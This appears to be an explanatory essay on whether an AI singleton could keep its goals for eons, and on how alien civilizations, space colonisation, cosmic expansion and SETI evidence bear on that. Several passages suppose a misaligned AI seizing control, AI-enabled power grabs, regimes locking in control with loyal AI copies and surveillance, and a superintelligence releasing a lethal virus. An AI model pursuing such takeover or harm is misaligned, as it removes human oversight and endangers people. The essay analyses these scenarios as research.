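# Alien civilizations and the permanence of an AI singleton

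## What is an AI singleton, and why would aliens bear on how long it lasts?

An AI singleton is a single power, run by an artificial intelligence or by people acting through one, that no rival within its domain can threaten. None exists yet. Philosophers and AI researchers study the idea because several of them think advanced AI could produce such a power this century, and that it could then keep the same goals for millions or even trillions of years. If they are right, whoever holds control at the start would shape almost all of future history. They acknowledge that their argument covers only challengers from Earth, and not an alien civilization of comparable strength. Working out whether such a civilization exists, when the singleton would meet it and what would happen next involves astronomy, physics and game theory.

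### Who would run it

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, internal or external, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

A democratic world republic would qualify as a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, meaning one far more capable than any human mind. A singleton can contain any number of people and groups who want different things, and a machine in charge might do so little beyond keeping order that its subjects would rarely notice it. Bostrom saw benefits in a singleton, since it could stop arms races that leave everyone worse off. The danger is that if a singleton goes bad, no neighboring state can invade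 it, take in its refugees or set a better example.

Different parties could hold power in an AI singleton. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse, might take control for itself. An aligned AI might hold the same position with its makers' approval, and then nearly everything would depend on what they asked it to do. Or a few people might rule through AI that does exactly as they say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power among people without acting independently, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an extreme case in which millions of superintelligent systems help one person seize power.

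Whether any such power will form is disputed, but the question of permanence assumes that one already has. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually produce a singleton of some kind. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge is more doubtful about the fast route, in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves all others behind. For this to happen, the leader's capability has to double several times before the nearest competitor catches up. If training each successor takes three to six months, a half-year lead allows only one or two rounds of improvement, which may not be enough. Millidge leans only weakly against the fast route, though, and an AI that could learn new skills without retraining would change this calculation.

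### Why it might keep its goals

Concentrated power is not necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explicitly states that anyone who claims permanence has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. The fullest attempt at an explanation is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever intellectual work people can do. Lock-in is a state in which some set of goals or institutions keeps control for an extremely long time.

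Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use uncertainty to define lock-in. A feature of the world becomes locked in when a wide range of possible long-run outcomes shrinks to a much smaller one. The feature can still change within that smaller range. For example, a government could change its laws every decade and still be locked in if it was never going to leave a narrow set of values.

Past regimes ended or changed for reasons that looked inescapable. Rulers died, their heirs disagreed with them, officials changed sides, subjects rebelled, and sooner or later a neighbor invaded or an invention upset the existing order. According to the lock-in argument, AGI would let a ruling power remove each of these causes.

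An AI singleton could keep its goals unchanged for a very long time by storing them digitally. Oral traditions drift and scribes make mistakes, but a digital file can be compared with its copies and repaired. Suppose that a bit of ordinary computer memory flips by accident with a probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per day. If the singleton keeps five copies of every bit and resets all five to the majority value once a day, an error survives only if at least three of the five flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³². For a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) over a billion years, the chance that even one bit goes wrong is roughly one in ten thousand. With three copies, about two million errors would be expected, so adding only two more copies makes a great difference.

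Protecting against accidents larger than a single flipped bit requires separate sites. If each of five sites has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of losing its data, and engineers restore a lost copy within a day, the chance that all five fail together in a billion years is about 0.04%. Both figures assume that failures are independent, which would not be true in a war or if every site had the same software fault. Keeping twenty-five copies of everything would be a heavy burden, but a regime would need that many only for a few crucial files.

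Readers also disagree about what a stored text means. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), which restates the argument, describes a way around this. The ruling power trains an AGI to understand a constitution and aim to enforce it, stores the trained system, and periodically reloads the original to check whether later versions have drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, with no need for a Supreme Court.

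AI officials, soldiers and police would not age, and the regime could copy the loyal ones without limit. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s with the means to upload his mind, or to train a close imitation of it, so that every member of the Politburo, the army and the police was another Stalin, with no reason to defect.

The remaining threat is rebellion by everyone else. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), note that governments already use AI for video surveillance and that researchers are testing it for lie detection. A regime with much better versions of both could find a conspiracy before it became dangerous. The Forethought essay goes further, arguing that a power able to choose the preferences of each new generation, digital or biological, would have little need for surveillance because people would never have wanted to rebel.

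Shocks from outside the political system would also become less of a threat. Better forecasting would reduce the harm from floods and epidemics, and new inventions would stop disrupting the political order once there was little left to invent. A regime would not need all of these protections at the start. Leaders secure for ten years could use that time to make themselves secure for twenty more, then forty, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity".

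The argument relies on reasoning about engineering and institutions and has no case to test it on. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly claim that lock-in would be feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. The steps about storage are the firmest, and the steps about minds are weaker. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe The Future* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that freedom from death does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no fixed lifespan, yet their values change greatly, and software rots even though it does not age. This weakens any case for lock-in that relies on immortality alone. The routine comparison with a stored original is meant to catch such drift, but it works only if the original can still judge successors that know far more than it does.

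Even a regime that copies its goals perfectly could misjudge what they require. Suppose it exists to maximize happiness, and one of its AIs finds a persuasive but mistaken argument for a more efficient way to produce happiness. If the argument exploits a flaw in how all the regime's AIs reason, they will abandon the regime's purpose while believing they still serve it. The regime could forbid nearly all its AIs to think about ethics or philosophy, but it would lose a great deal of understanding. It is unclear whether any filter could reliably catch the bad arguments.

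### The alien exception

Even if the argument is right, each of its steps deals with the regime's own files, staff or subjects, all of which are within its reach. An alien civilization would have developed outside that reach, with its own technology and perhaps a long head start. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore make an exception for aliens, which could be at least as powerful as the regime when the two first meet, however orderly the regime is internally.

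The older work on singletons already made an exception for aliens. By Bostrom's definition, a world government is not a singleton if alien civilizations are within reach of Earth, but one universe can contain several singletons if they are too far apart to affect each other. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) also explains why outsiders matter even when they never attack. A singleton can adopt policies that reduce its economic output, such as protecting ways of life that a competitive market would eliminate, because no rival can outgrow it. Once a rival exists, selection starts again between the powers themselves, and one that spends its resources on anything besides growth risks falling behind.

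Hanson writes in the Overcoming Bias review that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization for a very long time would face competition from "grabby" aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue here". Grabby, or expanding, civilizations spread quickly, last, visibly change the space they hold and prevent newcomers from arising there. The billion-year estimate comes from a statistical model and could be well off. Even if it is right, it weakens the lock-in claim less than Hanson's tone suggests. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman speak of at least millions of years and plausibly trillions, so a billion years is a thousand times their lower figure, though only a thousandth of the higher one.

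They offer three brief replies of their own. First, a civilization that already holds its territory may be impossible to dislodge, however strong the newcomer. Second, the meeting is probably very far off. Third, the expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant regions so far apart that nothing can pass between them, which would leave each ruler with no outsiders to fear. Under the first reply, the regime survives but has neighbors. Under the second, it may still fall, but later. Only the third would fully restore the original claim, and only for a singleton that had not met anyone by then.

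All of this is reasoning about things no one has observed. *What can we say about the cosmic host* likens the study of superintelligence to astrobiology, a would-be science with nothing yet to experiment on. The question of how a superintelligence and aliens would interact depends on both fields.

### Ended, bounded or changed

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton would stop being one as soon as an equal power came within reach, even if it lost no territory. But that label matters less than what happens to the singleton's control and goals. An encounter with aliens could limit their permanence in three different ways.

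Aliens could end the singleton by destroying it, conquering it or subverting the machines it runs on, and its goals would then no longer govern anything. People who hope that outsiders would one day topple a bad singleton have this outcome in mind. It is also the closest parallel to past invasions by neighboring states, though the invader's goals might be no better.

Aliens could instead limit the singleton's territory without ending its rule. It would stop expanding where it met space that others already held, but its reign within that border could last as long as the lock-in argument implies. How much smaller its territory would be depends on how crowded the universe is. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis, a strong version of the view that the universe is crowded. On this hypothesis, other civilizations would eventually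 take most of the resources that one from Earth could have taken, whether or not it ever left Earth. MacAskill makes a less confident guess in the same direction in the Forethought essay. He puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos at around 50% if all life on Earth died out.

The singleton and the aliens could also strike a deal that changes how the singleton behaves. It would keep its territory and power but give up a practice the aliens object to, or adopt one they want, in return for something it values. This change might be permanent. MacAskill describes how two countries could bind themselves indefinitely by verifying that every military and police AI on both sides is aligned with their treaty, and in principle two civilizations could do the same. Bostrom observed that a stable alliance able to enforce basic laws on its members would be a kind of singleton.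 On that view, a deal might make the original singleton part of a larger one that is equally hard to leave and has partly different goals.

A light year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometers. The nearest star after the Sun is a little over four light years away. The Milky Way, the galaxy that contains the Sun and at least a hundred billion other stars, is roughly 100,000 light years across, and the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away. Astronomers measure long times in gigayears, or billions of years. Earth is about 4.5 gigayears old and the universe about 13.8. Nothing travels faster than light, so an order sent from Earth to the far side of the galaxy would take more than ten times the length of recorded history to arrive.

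Centauri Dreams' *Bostrom* (2013) reported a consensus at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford that a civilization could colonize the whole Milky Way in a million years or less, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age. Yet nobody has found a sign of any civilization but our own, despite the many places where life could arise. This tension is called the Fermi paradox.

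## Would a singleton spread through space, and how far could it get?

A singleton from Earth could expand until it met aliens, or stay at home until they came to it. Its choice would depend partly on its goals, and many different goals would give it a reason to expand.

The most general reason to spread is to gain resources. With more energy and matter, a ruler can get more of what they want, whether that is happy citizens or monuments. The solar system offers roughly a billion times the energy that Earth receives as sunlight, according to the Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better*, and almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie beyond the solar system.

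Safety is another, weaker reason to spread. Complex life on Earth will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, and the Sun will swallow the planet several billion years later. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that a regime that only wanted to outlive Earth could settle a few nearby solar systems. Messages between them would take only a few years.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, give reasons to go much farther. A civilization confined to one galaxy could still destroy itself in a war. A civilization content to leave the universe empty might settle it anyway to stop others from getting there first. They also argue that in any civilization some group, perhaps a religious movement or people fleeing oppression, would eventually have enough energy to leave on its own. This last argument does not work for a singleton, which by definition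 can stop its subjects from leaving if it prefers to stay home.

### Why a ruler might forbid colonies

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Robin Hanson explains why a singleton might prefer not to spread through space. He expects a strong world government within a few centuries, and expects people to value it for limiting economic competition, population growth and changes in values. An independent colony could undo this, because its population could explode, its values could change, and its industries could outcompete those at home.

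The government would therefore want either to control its colonies tightly or to ban them. Tight control would be hard, because a distant colony cannot wait years for approval of each decision, and giving the colonists an equal say would slow the whole government down. A single colony that broke away and kept expanding could also undo the government's success with all the others, and this risk grows with the number of colonies and the distance between them. Banning settlement beyond some manageable distance might seem the simplest answer.

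Finnveden and colleagues worry that anyone who left a locked-in regime's territory could build a civilization that eventually threatened it. They therefore think unauthorized space travel is one of the few things such a regime would have to prevent. But they add that escape would probably stop being dangerous once the regime had sent out its own settlers and controlled everything within reach. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine "police probes" that would occupy the universe just to prevent such threats, even if their makers had no other use for it.

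The fear of losing control can therefore lead to a ban or to a rush to settle everything first. Much depends on whether the ruler can trust its settlers. A human government has good reason to doubt that its colonists' distant descendants will stay loyal. An AI that sends out copies of itself, each with a stored original to check against, has less reason to worry. So Hanson's argument is most persuasive for a singleton run by people and least persuasive for an AI that can keep its goals stable. The argument is also about political motives, and there is no case to test it on. Hanson developed it partly to explain how aliens could be behind some UFO sightings without having settled Earth.

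### Why staying home would not prevent a meeting

A singleton's ban on colonies would not bind other civilizations. Hanson accepts that a civilization that forbids expansion would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had expanded, but he suspects that a government would give little weight to a danger perhaps a billion years away. If they did meet, the singleton would have the resources of a few stars, while the newcomers might have those of many galaxies.

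A civilization in its path would get little warning, because the light from an expanding civilization travels only a little ahead of its frontier, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Suppose one starts a billion light years away and spreads at 80% of the speed of light. Leaving aside the expansion of space, astronomers on Earth would first see it after a billion years. By then its frontier would have covered 800 million light years, and it would arrive 250 million years later. At 99% of light speed, the warning would shrink to about ten million years. A civilization that wanted to go unnoticed could eliminate the warning by delaying all visible engineering in each galaxy until the light from it could no longer arrive before the frontier.

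Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could by now have reached the Milky Way from about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of light speed, the number is about 388 million.

### What a launch would take

These calculations are examples of what Armstrong and Sandberg call exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics permits and future engineers could plausibly build. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people will eventually be able to automate any task and do anything that happens in nature, including making machines that copy themselves.

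Armstrong and Sandberg's plan relies on self-replicating probes. Sending a whole fleet to each galaxy would take too many resources, so each galaxy gets a small machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds everything else from local materials, including more probes. An acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, does something similar when it grows into a tree that makes more acorns. The two settle on 30 grams for the replicator, including its AI, with an upper limit of 500 tons, the weight of a very conservative design from 1980.

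The probe weighs far more than the replicator because it must carry fuel to brake when it arrives. A launcher at home, such as an electromagnetic gun, can provide all the speed. The faster the probe travels, the better the braking fuel has to be.

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tons | 116 million | 30 minutes |
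| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tons | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |

The last column assumes a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg propose building it by taking Mercury apart. A square kilometer of solar panels on the planet's surface would power the first mining machines, which would throw material into orbit. Factories there would turn it into more collectors, which would power more mining. The mining would speed up as collectors were added and finish in about 31 years, with most of the planet removed in the last four.

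The six hours in the paper's title come from the fusion design. A 15-ton probe at 80% of light speed carries about 9 × 10²⁰ joules. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies, in case dust destroys one, takes about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules, or twice that if the launcher wastes half its energy. The swarm captures a third of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so it would collect the total in about 21,600 seconds, or six hours. With 500-ton replicators the job would take about 11,400 years, which is still short on a cosmic scale.

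Armstrong and Sandberg think their weakest assumptions are those about rocket efficiency and dust. At these speeds, even a tiny grain could destroy a probe. If intergalactic space held ten times as many large grains as they assumed, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group, the Milky Way, Andromeda and about fifty smaller galaxies, all held together by gravity. But that much dust would also hold back aliens, so a singleton confined to the Local Group would be safer from them.

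At 80% of light speed, a probe would cross the Milky Way in 125,000 years and could travel the 2.5 million light years to Andromeda in about 3.1 million years. News of its arrival would take another 2.5 million years to reach Earth. Even the low end of the lock-in claim, millions of years, leaves time for the journey to Andromeda, which would take about 0.02% of the present age of the universe.

### How far cosmic expansion lets anyone go

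The distances between groups of galaxies grow as space expands, so a probe or signal bound for a distant galaxy has to cross a growing gap. The expansion is also speeding up, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space. In their standard model, dark energy has a constant density, and these distances will eventually double every 12 billion years.

Ord measures how far it can get on a map of where galaxies are today. Let a(t) be the scale of the universe at time t compared with now. Light always covers one light year per year, but on today's map that is only 1/a(t) light years, and the total it can ever cover is

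R = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now into the infinite future.

Since a(t) eventually grows exponentially, light covers half as much distance on the map during each doubling as during the one before. The total is therefore finite, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. If distances were already doubling every 12 billion years, R would be 12 / ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. Space is currently expanding somewhat faster than that, so Ord's full calculation gives a smaller figure, 16.5 billion.

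Ord calls everything within this radius of 16.5 billion light years the affectable universe, the part that something leaving Earth now could ever reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies. The observable universe now extends 46.4 billion light years from Earth, so the affectable universe is (16.5 ÷ 46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of its volume.

Slower travel shrinks this region quickly. A ship that kept up 80% of light speed could reach 80% of the radius, which contains about half the volume. It would need propulsion along the way to keep up that speed, because the expansion of space slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes would coast all the way and reach only about 7.6 billion light years.

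A singleton that waited a million years to expand would lose only about 0.02% of the galaxies it could reach. About three galaxies become permanently unreachable each year, or one in five billion of those now within reach. A delay of a billion years would lose about 20%, and ten billion years about 80%. A cautious singleton could therefore spend a million years making sure it could trust its colonists before launching any. But these figures assume no competitors, and an alien civilization that had not waited might already hold some of those galaxies.

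### The closing date

Light that leaves the Milky Way roughly 150 billion years from now will be able to reach only places that are within about six million light years of it today. The next group of galaxies is farther away than that, so only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group will remain within reach, and most of them will eventually merge. Ord calls this the era of isolation. Other estimates of when it will start range from 100 to 175 billion years from now.

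Aliens face the same limit, so this is also the last date at which outsiders could disturb a singleton that held the whole group. For travelers at 80% of light speed, that date comes about four billion years sooner, and at 2% it comes about 80 billion years from now. Nothing that a civilization more than 33 billion light years away does from now on can ever affect any place that a power from Earth could reach.

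The expansion of space would protect a singleton only from threats outside the Local Group. It would not carry away aliens in Andromeda, because gravity is pulling that galaxy and the Milky Way together. A singleton that wanted to be safe forever would have to control the whole Local Group before the window closed. This gives even a singleton that dislikes colonies a reason to make the three-million-year trip to Andromeda.

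A singleton would have to wait more than ten times the present age of the universe before outsiders could no longer attack it. A regime that lasted only a billion years would get no protection from this. A regime that lasted ten trillion years would be open to outside attack for only the first 1.5% of its existence.

All of this assumes that dark energy keeps behaving much as it does now. Cosmologists describe it by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 in the standard model. Ord explains that if w stays between −1 and −1/3, the expansion keeps accelerating and still limits how far anyone can go. If w rises above −1/3, that limit disappears. A civilization would then eventually meet others on every side, however rare they were, and the alien exception would always apply. If w is below −1, expansion would eventually tear everything apart, including the regime.

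When Ord wrote, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. Since then the evidence that dark energy is changing has grown. *Dark Energy After DESI DR2* (Turyshev, 2026), a review of results from a large galaxy survey, finds a mild mismatch with the standard model, but also shows how errors in measuring exploding stars could distort the estimate. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports similar evidence from a catalog of almost 3,000 such explosions. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) mentions a remote possibility that expansion will reverse and the universe collapse. For now the expansion is still accelerating, according to *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026). But the closing date depends on what dark energy does over the next hundred billion years, and measurements of its past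 give only limited evidence about that.

### Would it still be one power?

A message sent across the Milky Way could not be answered for 200,000 years. If aliens arrived on the far side of the galaxy, the local branch of the singleton would have fought them or made terms long before Earth heard about it. A power this size could not be a single decision-making agency in the ordinary sense, as Bostrom's definition requires. Its branches could still follow the same goals and rules agreed before they left, and each could roughly predict what the others would do. That might be enough to stop a rival from arising in any of their star systems, which is most of what a singleton must do, but the branches could not make quick joint decisions.

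The branches might not stay alike. Hanson (2008) imagines colonists spreading out from Earth, hindered only by nature and each other, and has argued elsewhere that such a race favors colonies that expand as fast as possible and save nothing for later. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that this kind of selection needs many generations of colonies, each founding the next after a short hop. In their plan, probes go directly to almost every destination, so as few as two steps could separate the original culture from its most distant colony, giving the culture far fewer chances to change.

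Finnveden and colleagues expect that two branches meeting again after millions of years would have developed different habits and methods, but think that rules preserved unchanged from the start could settle any disagreements. That works only if both branches still follow the rules. If one had misread its goals without noticing, each might think the other had strayed from them. Ord suggests that a civilization whose values had changed enough might count as having been replaced by a new one.

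Many branches could never meet. Anything that travels more than about 8.2 billion light years from Earth, half the radius of the affectable universe, can never return or get a message back. Nearby groups of galaxies could exchange hundreds of messages and replies before the era of isolation, when no group could reach another. If a branch changed its goals then, it could not threaten the others, and they could not correct it.

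## Is there anyone out there to meet?

Estimates of how many alien civilizations exist are based on theories about how often they arise, checked against searches that have found nothing. The theories allow anything from a crowded galaxy to a universe with no other civilizations, and the searches rule out only part of that range.

### The Drake equation

The astronomer Frank Drake devised an equation for N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that people on Earth could detect. It multiplies seven factors:

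N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R* is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the average number of habitable planets around each such star. fl is the fraction of habitable planets where life starts, fi the fraction of those where it becomes intelligent, and fc the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Multiplying the first six factors gives the number of new detectable civilizations per year, and multiplying that by L gives the number that exist at any one time. If one appears each century and each stays detectable for 10,000 years, about 100 will exist at once.

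Astronomers have a fair idea of how fast stars form and how many have planets. The later factors are close to guesswork, because Earth is the only planet known to have life. Earth is also a biased sample, since nobody could ask the question on a planet where life never started. Published estimates of N run from 0.0003 to 100 million, and nearly two-thirds of them are above 100.

If we expect N civilizations in the galaxy, the chance that none exist is about e⁻ᴺ. For N = 100, that is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so people look for some special reason why we have detected none.

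### Why best guesses mislead

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses as if they were certain. They use an invented example with nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Multiplying the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives one in a billion, which in a galaxy of 100 billion stars would mean 100 civilizations and practically no chance of an empty galaxy.

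But suppose three of the nine factors are 0.02 instead of 0.1. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being that low or lower. The product falls by a factor of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so the expected number of civilizations drops from 100 to 0.8 and the chance of an empty galaxy rises to about 45%. When Sandberg and colleagues drew all nine factors at random many times, the galaxy came out empty 21.45% of the time. The average across all the draws is still 100 civilizations, but a few very crowded galaxies raise that average, and the typical draw gives only about nine.

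Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor in the Drake equation a range that reflects what scientists know. L, the length of time a civilization stays detectable, runs from 100 years to 10 billion. The factor with by far the widest range is fl, the chance that life starts on a habitable planet. It depends on how much suitable material the planet has, how long the right conditions last, and how often life starts in a given volume of that material. The material might fill deep water or only a thin film near a source of heat. The rate is even more uncertain. If life had to begin with a long molecule that came together by chance, the odds would shrink exponentially with the molecule's length, so a modest disagreement about the length would lead to an enormous one about the odds. Sandberg and colleagues therefore let the rate vary with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. They centered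 it on one origin of life per habitable planet, a generous choice that works against their conclusion.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) gives a 52% chance that we are alone in the Milky Way and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The mean number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way under its model is still 27 million, while the median is 0.32.

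These percentages reflect current human knowledge, and they depend heavily on how wide the range for fl is. Setting every other factor to its most optimistic published value lowers them only to 41% and 32%, but drawing all the factors from published guesses, which vary much less on fl, lowers them to 30% and 10%. Much of the paradox would return if there were good reason to think that chemistry reliably produces life on warm, wet planets. Finding life elsewhere that started independently of life on Earth would provide one.

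A singleton from Earth could meet only civilizations within about 33 billion light years, a region with roughly a third of the volume of the observable universe. A factor of three makes little difference when the uncertainty covers dozens of orders of magnitude, so 38% is still a fair estimate of the chance that nobody is within range today. But the Drake equation counts only civilizations that exist at one time, and a singleton that lasted billions of years could also meet some that have not arisen yet.

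### Searching galaxies for waste heat

A civilization that spread in the way Armstrong and Sandberg describe might be visible from very far away. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by energy use, with a Type II civilization using the output of a star and a Type III civilization using that of a whole galaxy. Most of the energy a civilization uses eventually becomes heat, which it has to radiate into space. At temperatures between about −170 and 330 degrees Celsius, this heat comes out mainly as mid-infrared light. A galaxy with a Type III civilization would therefore look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared than an ordinary galaxy.

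*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) explains how to turn infrared brightness into an upper limit on a civilization's energy use. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith 2015) applied the method to about 100,000 galaxies that NASA's infrared satellite WISE had observed. No galaxy was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared light, but 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be turning more than half.

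Those fifty are probably natural. Dust also absorbs starlight and gives off infrared, and galaxies forming many stars contain a lot of it. One of the fifty, Arp 220, formed when two galaxies merged. Radio observations can help separate the two cases, because the young stars that heat the dust also lead to radio emission, while waste heat from machines should not. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) used this test on the most suspicious galaxies and concluded that Type III civilizations are very rare or do not exist. *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021) continued the work with a catalog of about 300,000 radio sources, on the grounds that infrared data alone produce many false alarms.

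### Ten strange stars

Looking for the same heat around single stars is harder, because a star gives off far less light than a galaxy and a little nearby dust can imitate a Dyson swarm. (Most astronomers call any such structure a "Dyson sphere", whether it is a solid shell or a cloud of collectors.) *Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched about five million stars within 1,000 light years and found seven with unexplained infrared light, all of them M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Dyson spheres that caught between 7% and 17% of the starlight would fit the data.

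Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined these seven, labeled A to G, and added three fainter cases, H to J. The stars themselves looked ordinary and showed no sign of youth, so the usual explanation, a dusty disk around a young star, did not fit.

The light could also have come from something behind the stars. WISE's images are so blurred that a star and a distant galaxy a few arcseconds apart look like one object. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.) Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to A, B and G. Sharper images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere* (2025) helped trace the source near G to the center of a background galaxy.

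The James Webb Space Telescope has now settled two more Dyson sphere candidates, the stars D and E. A Dyson sphere at the temperature the data implied would be too close to its star for Webb to separate the two. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, instead found a dusty galaxy, billions of light years away, about one arcsecond from each star in the images. At the longest wavelength imaged, star D supplies only about 2% of the light.

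In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the nine candidates other than G against older images. They found strong evidence of a background source for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, ambiguous evidence for E, F, H and J, and almost none for D and I. Webb nevertheless found a galaxy behind D, so the lack of evidence for I is only weak evidence that nothing lies behind it. Webb's program includes A but not I.

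The original search, by Suazo and colleagues, underestimated how often this would happen. They calculated that 12 stars in every million would have a suitable galaxy within about three arcseconds, but they applied that rate only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some of those stars may have been detectable at those wavelengths only because a galaxy was behind them. Applying the rate to all five million stars gives about 60. That is too high, since other steps in the search would have removed many of these cases, but it shows that chance could plausibly account for all the candidates.

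### What the silence rules out

Sandberg and colleagues used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, to calculate how much different kinds of silence should change their estimates.

| Evidence | Chance we are alone in the Milky Way | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 52% | 38% |
| No civilization found around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
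| No civilization within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No Type III civilization in the galaxy survey | 66% | 54% |
| No sign that anyone ever settled our region | 99.6% | 85% |

A thousand stars is too small a sample to show much. The galaxy survey shows more, although its figures assume a 50% chance that Type III civilizations are possible and a 1% chance that any given civilization becomes one. Settlement matters most because it would bring the evidence to us. Even a single early civilization that expanded should have reached the solar system by now.

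Civilizations that use nearly all of their galaxy's starlight probably occur in fewer than one galaxy in 33,000, at least among galaxies like those in the survey. If the rate were one in 33,000, the survey's sample of 100,000 would contain about three, and the chance of finding none would be only 5%. But about 20 billion galaxies lie within reach of Earth, so even one in 33,000 would be 600,000 galaxies. The survey is even weaker evidence against civilizations that use a tenth of their galaxy's starlight, because they could easily be mistaken for dust.

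Someone could also have settled some of the surveyed galaxies since the light that WISE recorded left them. Project Hephaistos, which searches individual stars, has covered about one in 20,000 of those in the Milky Way and would detect only structures that exist now. A civilization that built a swarm like Armstrong and Sandberg's, launched its probes and took the swarm apart within a few decades would leave astronomers almost nothing to find.

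### Does AI end civilizations before they spread?

Some people explain the silence with a "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly everything on the way from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through space. The radio astronomer Garrett (2024) suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that the barrier is AI. Superintelligence might be only decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take centuries. So a typical civilization would face the dangers of AI while it still lived on one planet. Rival states might use AI weapons that escalate a conflict into nuclear war, or a superintelligence might decide that its makers are a nuisance and release a lethal virus.

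Garrett therefore estimates that civilizations last 100 to 200 years after they become detectable. With optimistic values for the other factors, the Drake equation reduces to N ≈ 0.01 × L, which gives one or two civilizations in the galaxy at a time. That would be consistent with the silence. But the calculation multiplies best guesses, a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord criticize, and if life rarely starts, that would explain the silence without AI.

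The larger problem is that an AI that kills its makers would survive them. It would have all the reasons to expand described earlier, and it would travel better than they could. Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the whole galaxy. The reply is that we see no such civilizations, so something must stop them too. A nuclear war that destroyed both the species and its machines would explain their absence, but a superintelligence that outlived its makers would not, unless it also destroyed itself or chose not to expand.

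The filter would also have to be almost perfect, with AI stopping all but about one in ten million civilizations. Garrett's own figures imply that a new civilization appears in the Milky Way every century, or ten million over the past billion years. If AI destroyed 99% of them, 100,000 would survive, and one that expanded would be enough to fill the galaxy.

The lack of any sign of aliens gives little reason to blame AI in particular, either. When Sandberg and colleagues updated on it, their median estimate of how long civilizations last fell by a factor of about two at most. Their median estimate of how often life starts fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, because that factor was the most uncertain to begin with. They say this would change if people were as uncertain about whether intelligent species become detectable, as someone who took Garrett's argument seriously might be. Even then,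 Garrett's argument works only for AI disasters that leave no lasting AI. If most civilizations produced a misaligned singleton that expanded, we should see signs of them across the sky. We don't, which suggests that few civilizations nearby ever got that far.

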